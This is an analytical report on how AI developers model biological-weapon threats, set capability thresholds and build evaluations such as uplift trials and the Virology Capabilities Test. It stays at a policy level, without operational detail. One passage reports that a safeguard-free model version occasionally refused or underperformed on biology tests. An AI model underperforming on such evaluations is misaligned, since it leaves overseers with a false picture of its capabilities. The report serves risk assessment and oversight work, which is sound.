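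Righetti's baseline of 0.15% is close to the surveyed experts' 0.3%, but neither estimate can be used to confirm the other. Righetti helped run the survey and used its answers as one of his sources. The estimates also don't measure quite the same thing, since his covers only lone attackers and the survey's covers every way humans could cause an epidemic.

Most participants in the survey expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was now about five times their baseline. Yet when the institute later surveyed 77 forecasters, the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. The panel was different, and the definition now included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so the two estimates aren't strictly comparable. Still, how people say they would react to a hypothetical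 test result may not reliably predict how worried they will be when it arrives.

Parry, Williams and colleagues also asked the forecasters in the later survey to predict the results of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI models from mid-2025 (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the group with just the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. Virologists were less accurate than superforecasters, with a median forecast of 40% for the AI group.

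After the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also said that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, they would roughly double their estimate, to 0.7%. Righetti's model is more sensitive to laboratory skill than the forecasters' estimates are. This may be partly because the forecasters were estimating all human-caused outbreaks, including accidents, so even a large rise in attacks by novices might only double the total.

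Forecasters thus underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated it in the laboratory. An analyst could have corrected for these errors if they had all been in the same direction.

### Where the numbers are weakest

There is very little historical data to calibrate these estimates. Nobody has deliberately caused an epidemic on the scale Righetti describes, so he has to estimate R from other kinds of cases. One database he uses contains 13 instances of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. He judges that about two STEM graduates in 30 years might have tried to cause an epidemic if they could, which works out at 0.01 attempts per million people a year. A comparison with attempts to assassinate US presidents gives a figure ten times higher. Public records may also miss many plots. For one toxin, they imply an incident in the United States about every three years, while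 some experts he spoke to put the true rate above ten a year.

Ability is also hard to estimate. Participants in an expert discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that variable biological data and the role of tacit knowledge make it hard to quantify uplift or set a credible baseline. A doubtful baseline affects both sides of the subtraction in the triplet.

The steps in a scenario are also correlated, so simply multiplying their probabilities is misleading. Suppose one attacker in ten can pass each of two steps. If the steps are independent, one in a hundred will pass both, but if the same capable people pass both, one in ten will. Each probability in the chain should therefore be the chance of success among those who have already got that far. Walsh's simulation draws each step separately, so it does not account for this correlation. Righetti tries to allow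 for it by raising the value of O for novices, because anyone who has managed the laboratory work is probably unusually able or determined. He sets the adjusted value by judgement and is inconsistent about it, giving 50% in his text but using 26% or 33% in his tables.

AI can also change these correlations. If a model helps less able people through the laboratory stage, the average person who reaches the next stage will be less able than before. Righetti assumes, reasonably but without data, that this roughly cancels out the help AI gives at the next stage, so O stays the same in the table even though the system has passed a test of that kind of help.

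Very small probabilities are the biggest difficulty in ranking scenarios. People find it hard to distinguish a yearly chance of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000, but confusing the two changes a scenario's expected harm tenfold. Righetti's baseline range for the chance of an epidemic, from 0.02% to 1.4%, spans a factor of 70. The consequences are nearly as hard to estimate, because rare disasters dominate the average. Most of the sources he compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but excluding events that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

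The choice of summary figure can affect the ranking. Righetti's headline numbers are the medians of his simulations, but expected damage is an average, which is higher than the median when the distribution has a long upper tail. An analyst who ranked one scenario by its median and another by its average could put them in the wrong order even if the biology was correct.

Neither quantitative study compares families of threats. Righetti estimates the risk of lone attackers causing epidemics, and the survey covers all human-caused epidemics. Neither gives a figure for chemical weapons or for state attackers, so the case for ranking pandemic agents above chemical ones rests on the qualitative arguments.

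### Why rank at all?

Walsh accepts that the triplet may be of limited use for exact calculation because it needs so many assumptions, but argues that even a relative understanding of risk helps people decide what to focus on. Without an explicit ranking, evaluators are likely to test whatever is easiest to measure, such as factual knowledge that can be tested with a multiple-choice quiz.

To illustrate a rough ranking, Walsh rates an unskilled attacker's chance of success as high for ideation, medium for delivery, and low for the three steps in between. These are one author's judgements, but if they are even roughly right, AI help with forming a plan matters less than help with carrying it out. Early studies by RAND and OpenAI measured planning, so the ranking would be reason enough for the next study to measure something else, even without an estimate of deaths.

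A ranking is more reliable when the scenarios are far apart. The bottom of Righetti's baseline range, 146 expected deaths a year, is far above the historical toll of biological terrorism, which was nine deaths in half a century. A modelled estimate and a historical count are not directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough that the order could hold despite large errors. The estimates for novices and lone trained scientists are much closer. A modest revision to R could reverse their order, so a developer would be unwise to drop either group based on these numbers.

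A breakdown like Righetti's also helps researchers decide what to study next. He considers the evidence fairly good on how many people have the relevant training and how deadly epidemics are, but poor on how many people would try and whether known agents would spread. More laboratory trials could narrow the uncertainty about L but would do little to narrow it for R, about which security agencies may hold information that developers and academics lack.

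Developers can also reduce the effect of a wrong ranking by choosing tests that apply to several scenarios. Anthropic is more inclined to prioritise a threat if work on it would also help with others. A test of whether a model can troubleshoot experiments, for example, is relevant to scenarios involving a novice, a disgruntled graduate student or a small funded team, so its results would still be useful if the developer had ranked those three wrongly.

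## How does a scenario become a capability threshold?

Once a developer has ranked its scenarios, it has to decide how capable a model must become before the developer acts on them. Deciding early helps, because a developer that has just paid to train a model has an incentive to conclude that the model is safe.

In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), analysts first identify the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then define the minimum abilities a model would need for one of those paths. In the known-weapon scenario, the attacker lacks expertise, so the relevant ability is supplying that expertise. The resulting threshold specifies an actor, a kind of help and an outcome. It leaves out much of the scenario, such as how many people would attempt an attack and whether an outbreak would spread, because no test of a model can reveal these.

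### Four kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2025 brief describes four ways to set a threshold. The simplest is a compute threshold, a limit on the computing power used to train a model. A developer knows how much computing power a model will use before training starts, but two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in their biological capabilities.

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. It is the most direct measure and the hardest to apply. Suppose a company promised not to raise the annual chance of an epidemic by more than half a percentage point. Righetti's estimate of that chance is so uncertain that the company could hardly tell whether it had kept its promise.

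An outcome-based threshold starts from a scenario, such as a non-expert making a weapon with AI help, and depends on how much the model contributes. It links the model to a real harm, but realistic scenarios are hard to define and test. A capability threshold is a specific ability that could create unacceptable risk without added safeguards.

Most developers chose capability thresholds for biology. The Forum describes this as a compromise, because capability is easier to measure than risk and a better indicator of danger than computing power. In practice, capabilities are hard to separate from outcomes. A typical capability threshold is that a model can significantly help a non-expert produce a weapon, which is itself a small scenario with an outcome. Nobody can ethically run that scenario from start to finish, so developers still have to infer whether a model has the capability.

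### What the developers agree on

The Forum compared the frameworks of six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It found that all six used slight variations on the same test of whether a model significantly helps non-experts to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. Help counts if it meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time they have traditionally needed.

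The agreement covers only low-skilled actors. Several of the frameworks also had thresholds for experts, but the Forum found no full consensus on those. Reaching the shared threshold also does not mean that an attack has become likely, since information alone may not give anyone access to a laboratory or materials.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both rewritten their thresholds since the Forum's comparison. The table below uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. Google DeepMind's entry reflects its April 2026 framework, as summarised in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI member. OpenAI's wording comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose High and Critical levels it was still applying to new models in 2026. The other three entries date from May 2025.

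| Developer | Actor | How much help | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | "Material uplift" | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic (CB-1) | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a STEM degree | "Significantly help" | None in the threshold itself |
| Google DeepMind | Low- to medium-resourced actors | Enough to create a "material risk" of attack | Other public models, at a later stage |
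| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill | "Sufficient" to succeed at complex work | Public resources available now |
| Microsoft | Medium-skilled actors (High) or low-skilled ones (Critical) | "Meaningful uplift" or "significantly lowers the barriers" | None given |
| OpenAI (High) | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 |

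### Who counts as a non-expert?

OpenAI and Anthropic both assume an actor with some technical training. Microsoft calls a person with a STEM education medium-skilled, and part of its top level applies only to people with less skill. In Righetti's model, people with less relevant training outnumber STEM graduates ten to one, so the choice of skill level can greatly change the number of potential attackers. Google DeepMind describes actors by their resources, which puts a poorly funded specialist in the same class as a poorly funded beginner.

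In 2025, Anthropic's threshold also specified that the attacker had funding and up to a year. The current wording of CB-1 includes neither, so evaluators have to take the time limit from another part of Anthropic's threat model. The limit matters because an AI model that helps a novice succeed in a year may be much less useful to one who has a month.

The thresholds also cover different stages of an attack. OpenAI's High level covers creating a known threat, while Amazon's and Anthropic's thresholds also include deploying it. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's level first even if all three companies assumed the same actor. Amazon also requires that the non-expert be able to produce and deploy the weapon "reliably", so occasional success would not be enough.

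### How much help is significant?

None of the frameworks attaches a number to "significant", "meaningful" or "material". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the High threshold because it could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Of Righetti's 20 million STEM graduates, 0.01% is 2,000 people, a small addition to the 200,000 he assumes could already make a virus under good laboratory conditions. Enabling all 20 million would greatly increase the threat.

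The outcome can also differ between documents. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card describes the High threshold as meaningfully helping a novice "to create severe biological harm". The framework refers to creating known biological or chemical threats, some of which might do limited damage, so an evaluator using the system card's version could set a higher bar.

A developer could remove much of this ambiguity by deciding before an uplift study who may take part, which threats are in scope and how large a difference would count as significant. Any number would be somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could dispute it more easily than the word "significant", which a company can apply differently to each model without changing its policy.

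### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the size of the gain. Suppose volunteers score 40 points on a harmless planning exercise using the tools of 2021, and each year's new models add 5 points. An evaluator who compares each model with what was available just before it will see a gain of 5 points every year, while one who keeps the 2021 baseline will see a gain of 25 points after five years. A company that acts only on gains above 10 points would never act under the first method, but would act in the third year under the second.

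The Forum calls this problem a "shifting goalpost" and sees a fixed year as one way to avoid it, but warns that a fixed year may become too inflexible as the wider risk changes. If equally capable models are already widely available, a new one might far exceed a 2021 baseline while adding little danger. The two baselines correspond to the two kinds of risk in Anthropic's Risk Reports. A fixed baseline helps to track absolute risk and a current one helps to measure marginal risk, so a developer that uses only one will miss part of the risk.

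The year chosen for a fixed baseline can also change how much uplift a model shows. OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, so all the help that people get from modern chatbots counts as uplift. Anthropic's 2025 threshold used online resources from 2023, and CB-2 now uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic's baseline therefore already includes some help from chatbots, and the same model could show less uplift against it than against OpenAI's.

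After a model reaches a threshold, Google DeepMind also compares it with other public models when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It considers what those models can do and how well their developers protect them. If rivals offer similar abilities with few safeguards, it regards the risk added by its own release as probably low. That may be true of a single release, but if every company reasons this way, the result is what the Forum calls "risk creep".

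### CB-1 and CB-2

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) notes that Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite divided chemical and biological risks into novel and non-novel weapons. CB-1, the threshold for non-novel weapons, is the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain, and deploy, such weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The wording was the same in July as in February.

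CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, has changed more. It developed from a threshold that Anthropic added in March 2025 for moderately resourced state programmes.

| Version | Actor | What the model can do | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Substantially improve weapons development, for example through novel designs or much faster work | Not specified |
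| February 2026 | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Significantly help to create or obtain weapons and deploy them | Far beyond COVID-19 |
| May 2026 | A well-resourced team | Functionally substitute for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The May revision, version 3.3, is much more specific about the actor. Anthropic's example is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading international programmes. With the model, this team could design and deploy a weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds by Anthropic's suggestion, whom it would otherwise have needed.

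Anthropic calls this change a revision in the policy's changelog. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the first model it released under the new wording, it calls the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". It adds that its past arguments for why models fell short of the old threshold would also work for the new one.

thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, accepts the word "revision" but not "clarification". He argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach, so the change weakens the policy. He also disputes the underlying threat model. A shortage of world-class specialists is one barrier among many, and a well-funded state might succeed with less distinguished scientists. A model could also be dangerous without helping a team through the entire process, which the new wording appears to require.

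A second commentary, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, also describes the change as a revision that raises the threshold. Anthropic ran only automated biological tests on Opus 4.8, reasoning that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Mythos Preview, which had not crossed CB-2. But Anthropic had assessed Mythos Preview under the old wording. The commentary points out that if the two thresholds differ, the earlier decision is a weaker reason to skip new tests.

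The last column of the table shows one way in which the threshold became easier to meet. In February, the weapon had to have the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19, but since May, comparable damage has been enough. A model that replaced a scarce specialist in developing a weapon with the potential for COVID-scale damage would meet the new threshold and arguably not the old one. Critics who call the new threshold "strictly harder" to meet overlook this change and overstate their case.

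The critics are probably right about the overall effect, though, because a model should cross the threshold later under the narrower definition of help. The March 2025 version counted substantial acceleration of existing work. The May 2026 version doesn't mention it, even though Anthropic acknowledged in the Opus 4.8 system card that it was uncertain how much the model might speed up attackers who already had expertise.

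### Do thresholds move as models approach them?

The argument about wording stems from a worry about incentives. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's own view that its earlier policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. A company in that position can interpret the evidence in its own favor or change the threshold.

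thezvi expects frontier developers to do the second when a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless. He also expects them to add protections when a model falls short on paper but is obviously dangerous. On this view, the written threshold matters less than the company's judgement at the time, and he thinks developers should sometimes honour a threshold even when they believe that a particular crossing shouldn't count. He does not want thresholds to be permanent, because a company that could never relax a rule would avoid writing strict ones. His complaint is that companies change the rules too easily, especially when a release is pending.

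The CB-2 revision is weak evidence for this pattern. Anthropic had already concluded that its models did not meet the threshold under the old wording, so the revision did not reverse a published finding. As thezvi understands it, Opus 4.8 did not cross the old threshold either. But Anthropic wrote and revised the rule and judged its own models against both versions, so outsiders mostly have to trust its word. It could settle much of the dispute by reporting results against both the old and new wording for its next few models.

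Crossing CB-2 also places fewer demands on Anthropic than it might once have. The February rewrite dropped the implied promise to pause if the company could not keep risks acceptable. For CB-2, Anthropic now plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses, and to share with governments its policy recommendations about the most worrying threats. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt them alone. This gives Anthropic less incentive to avoid declaring a crossing, but it also makes the declaration less consequential.

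### Warning levels below the threshold

Thresholds such as CB-2 describe the end of a long process that nobody can ethically test in full. Evaluators therefore need signs that a model can help throughout the process to conclude that it has crossed the threshold, but they can conclude that it hasn't from a single stage where it falls short or the evidence is unclear. Even honest evaluators could keep answering "not yet" while models improve at most of the stages.

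Developers sometimes compensate by acting early. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. This decision was discretionary, and another company with the same evidence could have decided differently.

One proposal is to keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add intermediate warning levels, each tied to a particular bottleneck. Developers would base these levels on measurements such as how much faster people finish a task in an uplift study, or how often a human has to correct the model. They could set separate levels for knowledge and practical execution. For each level, the developer would commit in advance to a result that triggers a response. Partial evidence would then require some action, and a company that wanted to do nothing would have to explain why.

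In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) refined its critical capability levels to identify the threats that need the most rigorous treatment. In April 2026, it added tracked capability levels below some of them, with proportionately lighter assessment and mitigation. The GovAI commentary calls this good practice but finds the biological version unclear. The two levels cover the same actors and differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and Google DeepMind doesn't explain the difference. Evaluators measure what a model can do, so they will struggle to tell which level it has reached if only the size of the resulting harm separates the two.

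Google DeepMind also uses alert thresholds, which are meant to show that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff investigate how close it is to the critical level and plan a response. If they judge that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, they may reset the alert threshold. This is sensible when the original threshold was too sensitive, but it gives the company the same discretion that worries critics of CB-2.

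Intermediate levels would have the same weakness unless the developer made them hard to change. They could also produce so many warnings that staff stopped taking them seriously. AI models matched top virologists on a written test years before most forecasters expected, and a warning level based on that test alone would have been reached without showing much about laboratory work. Tying each level to a bottleneck would help, provided the developer had identified the right bottlenecks.

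### Triggers and scenarios

Experts outside the companies have also asked for more measurable thresholds. The research organisation RAND Europe helped convene about 25 specialists from government, industry and research institutions alongside the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris. According to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, participants wanted to move from broad hypothetical scenarios to specific, measurable indicators of risk. They strongly supported "if-then" frameworks, in which a concrete trigger leads to a response agreed in advance.

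The workshop was small, and RAND reports themes instead of votes. Participants recommended scenario planning to strengthen preparedness, so the findings don't imply that developers should stop writing scenarios. Without a scenario, a developer would have no basis for choosing one indicator over another or deciding which response a trigger should lead to.

Anthropic has moved away from using fixed tests to decide when a model has crossed a capability threshold. Its first policy, in 2023, specified tests in advance and required a sixfold safety buffer to allow for further scaling. In October 2024, it replaced those tests with a requirement to argue that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Anthropic said that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too conservative, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to set a precise buffer. Its current policy still doesn't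 specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The Frontier Model Forum also considers a single evaluation unlikely to settle whether a model has reached a threshold, and recommends weighing several kinds of evidence together. It lists tasks that could serve as indicators, from assessing scientific ideas to carrying out biological research autonomously, but doesn't specify which combination of results would be enough.

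A fixed trigger can become obsolete within a year, while a holistic judgement is hard for outsiders to check and easy for a company to skew in its own favour. Developers could get some of the benefits of both by fixing their triggers for each generation of models and revising them between releases, when no launch depends on the decision.

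## How are evaluations built to match a scenario?

Fixed triggers and holistic judgements both depend on test results that are relevant to the scenario. Evaluators get these results by dividing the scenario into broad bottlenecks and choosing a type of test for each, based mainly on what the attacker lacks. If the attacker lacks facts, evaluators can use a set of questions to check whether a model can supply them. If the attacker can't work out why an experiment failed, evaluators will learn more by observing how people solve problems with the model's help.

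### From bottleneck to test

The Frontier Model Forum's December 2024 taxonomy classifies each test by its method (benchmark, red-team exercise or controlled study) and by its domain, meaning the kind of ability it measures. It has four domains:

- **Scientific knowledge:** general biological facts and concepts.
- **Scientific reasoning:** research skills such as reviewing literature and interpreting graphs.
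- **Hazardous biological knowledge:** the specialised knowledge someone would need for a particular step towards a biological threat.
- **Automated processes:** work that the model does itself instead of explaining it to a person.

The Forum divides hazardous knowledge into six steps: ideation, design, acquisition, building, release and amplification. Amplification means increasing an attack's effect on society without changing its physical effect. A developer that sorts its tests by step can see which parts of a scenario it has neglected. It might find, for example, that it has thousands of questions on general biology but none on the step that stops most attackers.

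In its May 2025 brief on thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum listed five abilities that could indicate that a model gives non-experts serious help. It recommended a "bottleneck assessment" for each, to find out whether the model performs significantly better than other available resources. An appendix suggests which tests to use.

| What the model might help with | Suggested tests |
|---|---|
| Generating or assessing ideas | Red-teaming with experts, possibly also uplift studies |
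| Obtaining materials and equipment | Possibly uplift studies |
| Design and formulation, including troubleshooting | Uplift studies with non-experts |
| Release | Possibly uplift studies |
| Autonomous biological research | Benchmarks and representative laboratory tasks |

Uplift studies appear in four of the five rows, but evaluators had used benchmarks more often. Of the 18 public evaluations and model reports listed in the 2024 taxonomy, 12 included benchmarks and only six included a controlled study. Cost probably explains much of the difference, since evaluators can rerun an automated benchmark on every new model but must recruit people again for each new uplift study.

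The participants in an uplift study also need to resemble the attacker. Science students might stand in for the novice in the known-weapon scenario, but a study of novel weapons may need people with scarce skills.

Evaluators must also decide which version of the model to test. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, several biological results come from an earlier "helpful-only" version. Anthropic had removed that version's safeguards so that refusals would not hide what it could do. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks, though Anthropic doubts that this affected its conclusions.

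### A planning trial for the known-weapon scenario

Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4, reported in the model's 2025 system card, is an example of a test built for a scenario. The actor was someone without specialist expertise, and the bottleneck was planning how to obtain a known biological weapon. As a baseline, one group of participants wrote plans using only internet resources, while another group also had Claude Opus 4. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans rather than Anthropic.

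The control group scored 25%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points. As a ratio, the uplift is:

63% ÷ 25% ≈ 2.5

Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.53, presumably using unrounded scores. This was below its threshold of 2.8, but not by a clear margin. The control group scored 25%. The uplift would have reached the threshold if the other group had scored 70%, which is well within the margin of error, or if the control group had scored 22%.

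A ratio also has a ceiling, because no plan can score more than 100%. The largest possible uplift in this trial was fourfold. If the control group had scored 40%, the largest possible uplift would have been 2.5-fold, and even a perfect model would have stayed below the threshold. This could become a practical problem as freely available tools improve and control groups score higher. Also reporting the gain in percentage points, which was 38 here, makes the problem easier to notice.

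Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections as a precaution, even though the measured uplift was below the 2.8 threshold. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* calls this decision largely justified, but also finds that existing tests were not strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons.

These results are for a 2025 model and are weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic reported two uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic biological scenarios. Anthropic may skip such trials for models that aren't more capable than existing frontier models, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment.

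### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures laboratory troubleshooting, another bottleneck in the known-weapon scenario. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions based on their laboratory experience. After review, editing and trials with non-experts, 322 questions remained, 221 of which included an image.

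The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) cover fundamental, visual and tacit knowledge of virology methods that could be misused. SecureBio left out general molecular biology because it would have made the test less specific, and overtly hazardous material because it would have made the test dangerous to share. The VCT therefore uses relatively safe questions to measure a skill that would also matter in a dangerous project.

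In the multiple-choice version, a question can have several right answers, and the test-taker must select all of them. This helps explain why even experts score low. When the test appeared in 2025, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Each virologist answered only some of the questions. In one-to-one comparisons on those questions, o3 outscored 94% of the virologists.

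Scores have risen since then. In April 2026, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 scored 52% and outperformed every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026) gives the latest figures, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring about 61% against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The model also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, a new version with answers that are harder to guess through shortcuts, which suggests that shortcuts had not inflated its original score by much.

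SecureBio's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra exclude questions that the model refused to answer. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and gets seven of the other ten right. Its score is 7% if refusals count as wrong and 70% if they are left out. The higher figure is a better guide to the model's knowledge, but the ten questions it answered may not be typical of the rest. Refusals matter less for the VCT than for some related tests. On SecureBio's test of knowledge about especially worrying human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions.

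Anthropic considers a VCT score notable if it is at least 22.1%, the expert average. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. The leading models now exceed the expert average so easily that developers can't use it to decide which of them needs more attention. A score below the average could still be useful evidence that a smaller model poses less concern.

Small differences between VCT scores need careful interpretation. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's old version of the test (59% to 56%) but lower on the updated version (55% to 59%). Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful.

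Comparing results from different companies is even harder. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined the reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and o3, all of which used variations of the VCT. Only the Gemini report included labelled confidence intervals, but it gave no human baseline scores. Readers therefore could not easily tell whether a difference between two models' scores was larger than the noise, or how Gemini compared with a virologist.

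The test also covers only part of what a novice would need. A model can choose the right explanation when the question describes the problem clearly, but a beginner may not know which details to mention. Only a wet-lab trial can directly test whether beginners can turn good advice into successful experiments.

### Combining scores into one index

SecureBio also combines several tests into its Bio Capabilities Index, a single score meant to compare a model's abilities with those of earlier models. The tests cover abilities such as troubleshooting experiments and writing code to operate laboratory machines. SecureBio released the index in June 2026 as part of a public dashboard that covers nine model companies and more than three years of results.

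The index uses the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability from Epoch AI. The method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so two models can be placed on the same scale even if they took somewhat different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough. The scores are relative, so they show which model is ahead but not how dangerous either one is.

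SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports a clear rise in the index across successive generations of models. Some newer models score below older ones from the same family because they refuse more questions, but the overall trend is upward even when refusals count against a model.

An index can reveal a sudden jump that calls for closer testing. It is less useful for deciding whether a model matches a particular scenario, because gains at one bottleneck can offset losses at another. In SecureBio's results, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than earlier models on virology and human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and highly specialised biological knowledge. A single number can't serve both a developer worried about novices, who would care most about troubleshooting, and one worried about novel weapons, who might care more about specialised knowledge.

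### Starting from the threat

Most biological benchmarks start from a body of knowledge. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, start from the threat. Their paper, the first of three from December 2025, describes a hierarchy with five levels:

1. Categories are the broad activities in a biological attack, such as production.
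2. Elements are the parts of a category.
3. Tasks are the specific activities that contribute to an element.
4. Queries are what an attacker might want to know in order to complete a task.
5. Prompts are the exact words that evaluators give the model.

With this structure, evaluators can trace a worrying answer back to the part of the threat it would help with. They can also combine results at any level to see whether a model helps more with one category than another.

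Ackerman and colleagues argue that large sets of unconnected questions can hide this information. A model that answers 25 of 100 questions correctly gets the same score whether its correct answers are scattered across many subjects or cover one task from start to finish. Scattered answers may be of little practical use, but a model that can answer questions about every step of a task could help a lot with it. Scores can also exaggerate progress, because one modest improvement in a skill can look like 20 improvements if 20 questions depend on that skill.

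They also criticise existing benchmarks for overlooking differences between attackers. A state may want help with advanced techniques, while a small extremist group may need help with basics. Questions that would challenge a specialist test little of what the small group needs, but questions suited to the group can be almost identical to those an innocent beginner would ask, which makes the results hard to interpret.

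Their third criticism is that much of an attack falls outside biology. Attackers must also choose a target and avoid detection, and these decisions interact with the technical ones. A model's availability could also affect whether someone decides to try. This effect mattered a great deal in Righetti's estimates, but a biology quiz can't measure it.

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) also point out that most benchmarks measure whether an answer is right, even though an attacker might have found the same answer with a search engine. They add that a model's performance on a well-studied, harmless organism may not predict its performance on a dangerous one, because the published records on the two differ.

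These criticisms apply most strongly to large sets of multiple-choice questions. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the first paper's main example of an existing biosecurity benchmark, is a set of 1,273 such questions. The criticisms apply less to a mixed portfolio that includes uplift trials, or to the VCT, whose expert baseline already includes internet access. Virologists with a search engine average 22% on the VCT, so a novice with one would probably do no better. But the VCT omits overtly hazardous material, so the worry about stand-ins still applies to it.

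The researchers turned their hierarchy into a benchmark of 1,010 prompts, chosen because traditional search tools could not supply adequate answers. They then tested it on an openly available model, which they did not name because it refused few requests. Fifteen experts in microbiology, biodefence and covert operations rated the answers, with each expert assessing roughly 200 to 400. They used five scales:

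- accuracy
- completeness
- novelty compared with existing knowledge
- how likely a typical user would be to accept the answer
- how hazardous the answer would be if it became public

The scale for user acceptance is useful because an attacker may ignore a correct answer that sounds doubtful, or waste weeks on a wrong one that sounds convincing, and a score for accuracy would miss both effects. However, the prompts call for long, open-ended answers, which the researchers considered unsuitable for automatic grading, so a developer that releases a new model every few months could struggle to recruit 15 suitable experts each time.

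The benchmark also covers only bacterial threats, while Righetti's epidemic scenario and much of SecureBio's testing concern viruses. Any gap in the threat model also leaves a gap in the hierarchy. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody who builds these benchmarks has planned or carried out a biological attack. They have to rely on past cases and deduction, so an attacker could find a route their questions don't cover.

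### Why novel weapons are harder to test

Past cases are even less useful for novel weapons. Evaluators can check a model's answers about a known weapon against established knowledge. There is no such answer key for a weapon that does not exist, and writing one would itself be dangerous research.

A human baseline is also hard to establish for Anthropic's current CB-2 threshold, which concerns expertise that perhaps a few hundred people have. A large controlled trial would therefore be very difficult to staff. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, call uplift for "super-experts" the most challenging case to measure.

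Evaluators have responded with harmless research problems, predictions they can check, and exercises in which experts probe the model. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic worked on a defensive problem with Frontier Design Group, some of whose staff co-wrote the benchmark papers. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered pathogen. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists.

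The teams with a specialist scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell which teams had one. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, although specialists were still better at spotting subtle technical problems.

This exercise fits the scenario well because CB-2 depends on whether a model can replace a scarce specialist. But every team had the model, so the exercise can test whether specialist knowledge still matters when people have AI help, not how much that help adds. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought they couldn't have completed the task without the model. Their view is informative, but it can't replace a control group. Five teams are also too few to separate the effect of expertise from differences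 in individual ability.

Other tests have answers that a computer can check. Anthropic used two that measure how well a model can predict what a biological sequence will do, one of which has a baseline from 57 people skilled in both biology and machine learning. On an earlier test of this kind, Claude Mythos Preview scored above the 75th percentile of human specialists but did not consistently match the 90th, according to *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on its system card. These tasks are probably harmless, but they cover only a narrow part of what a world-leading specialist does.

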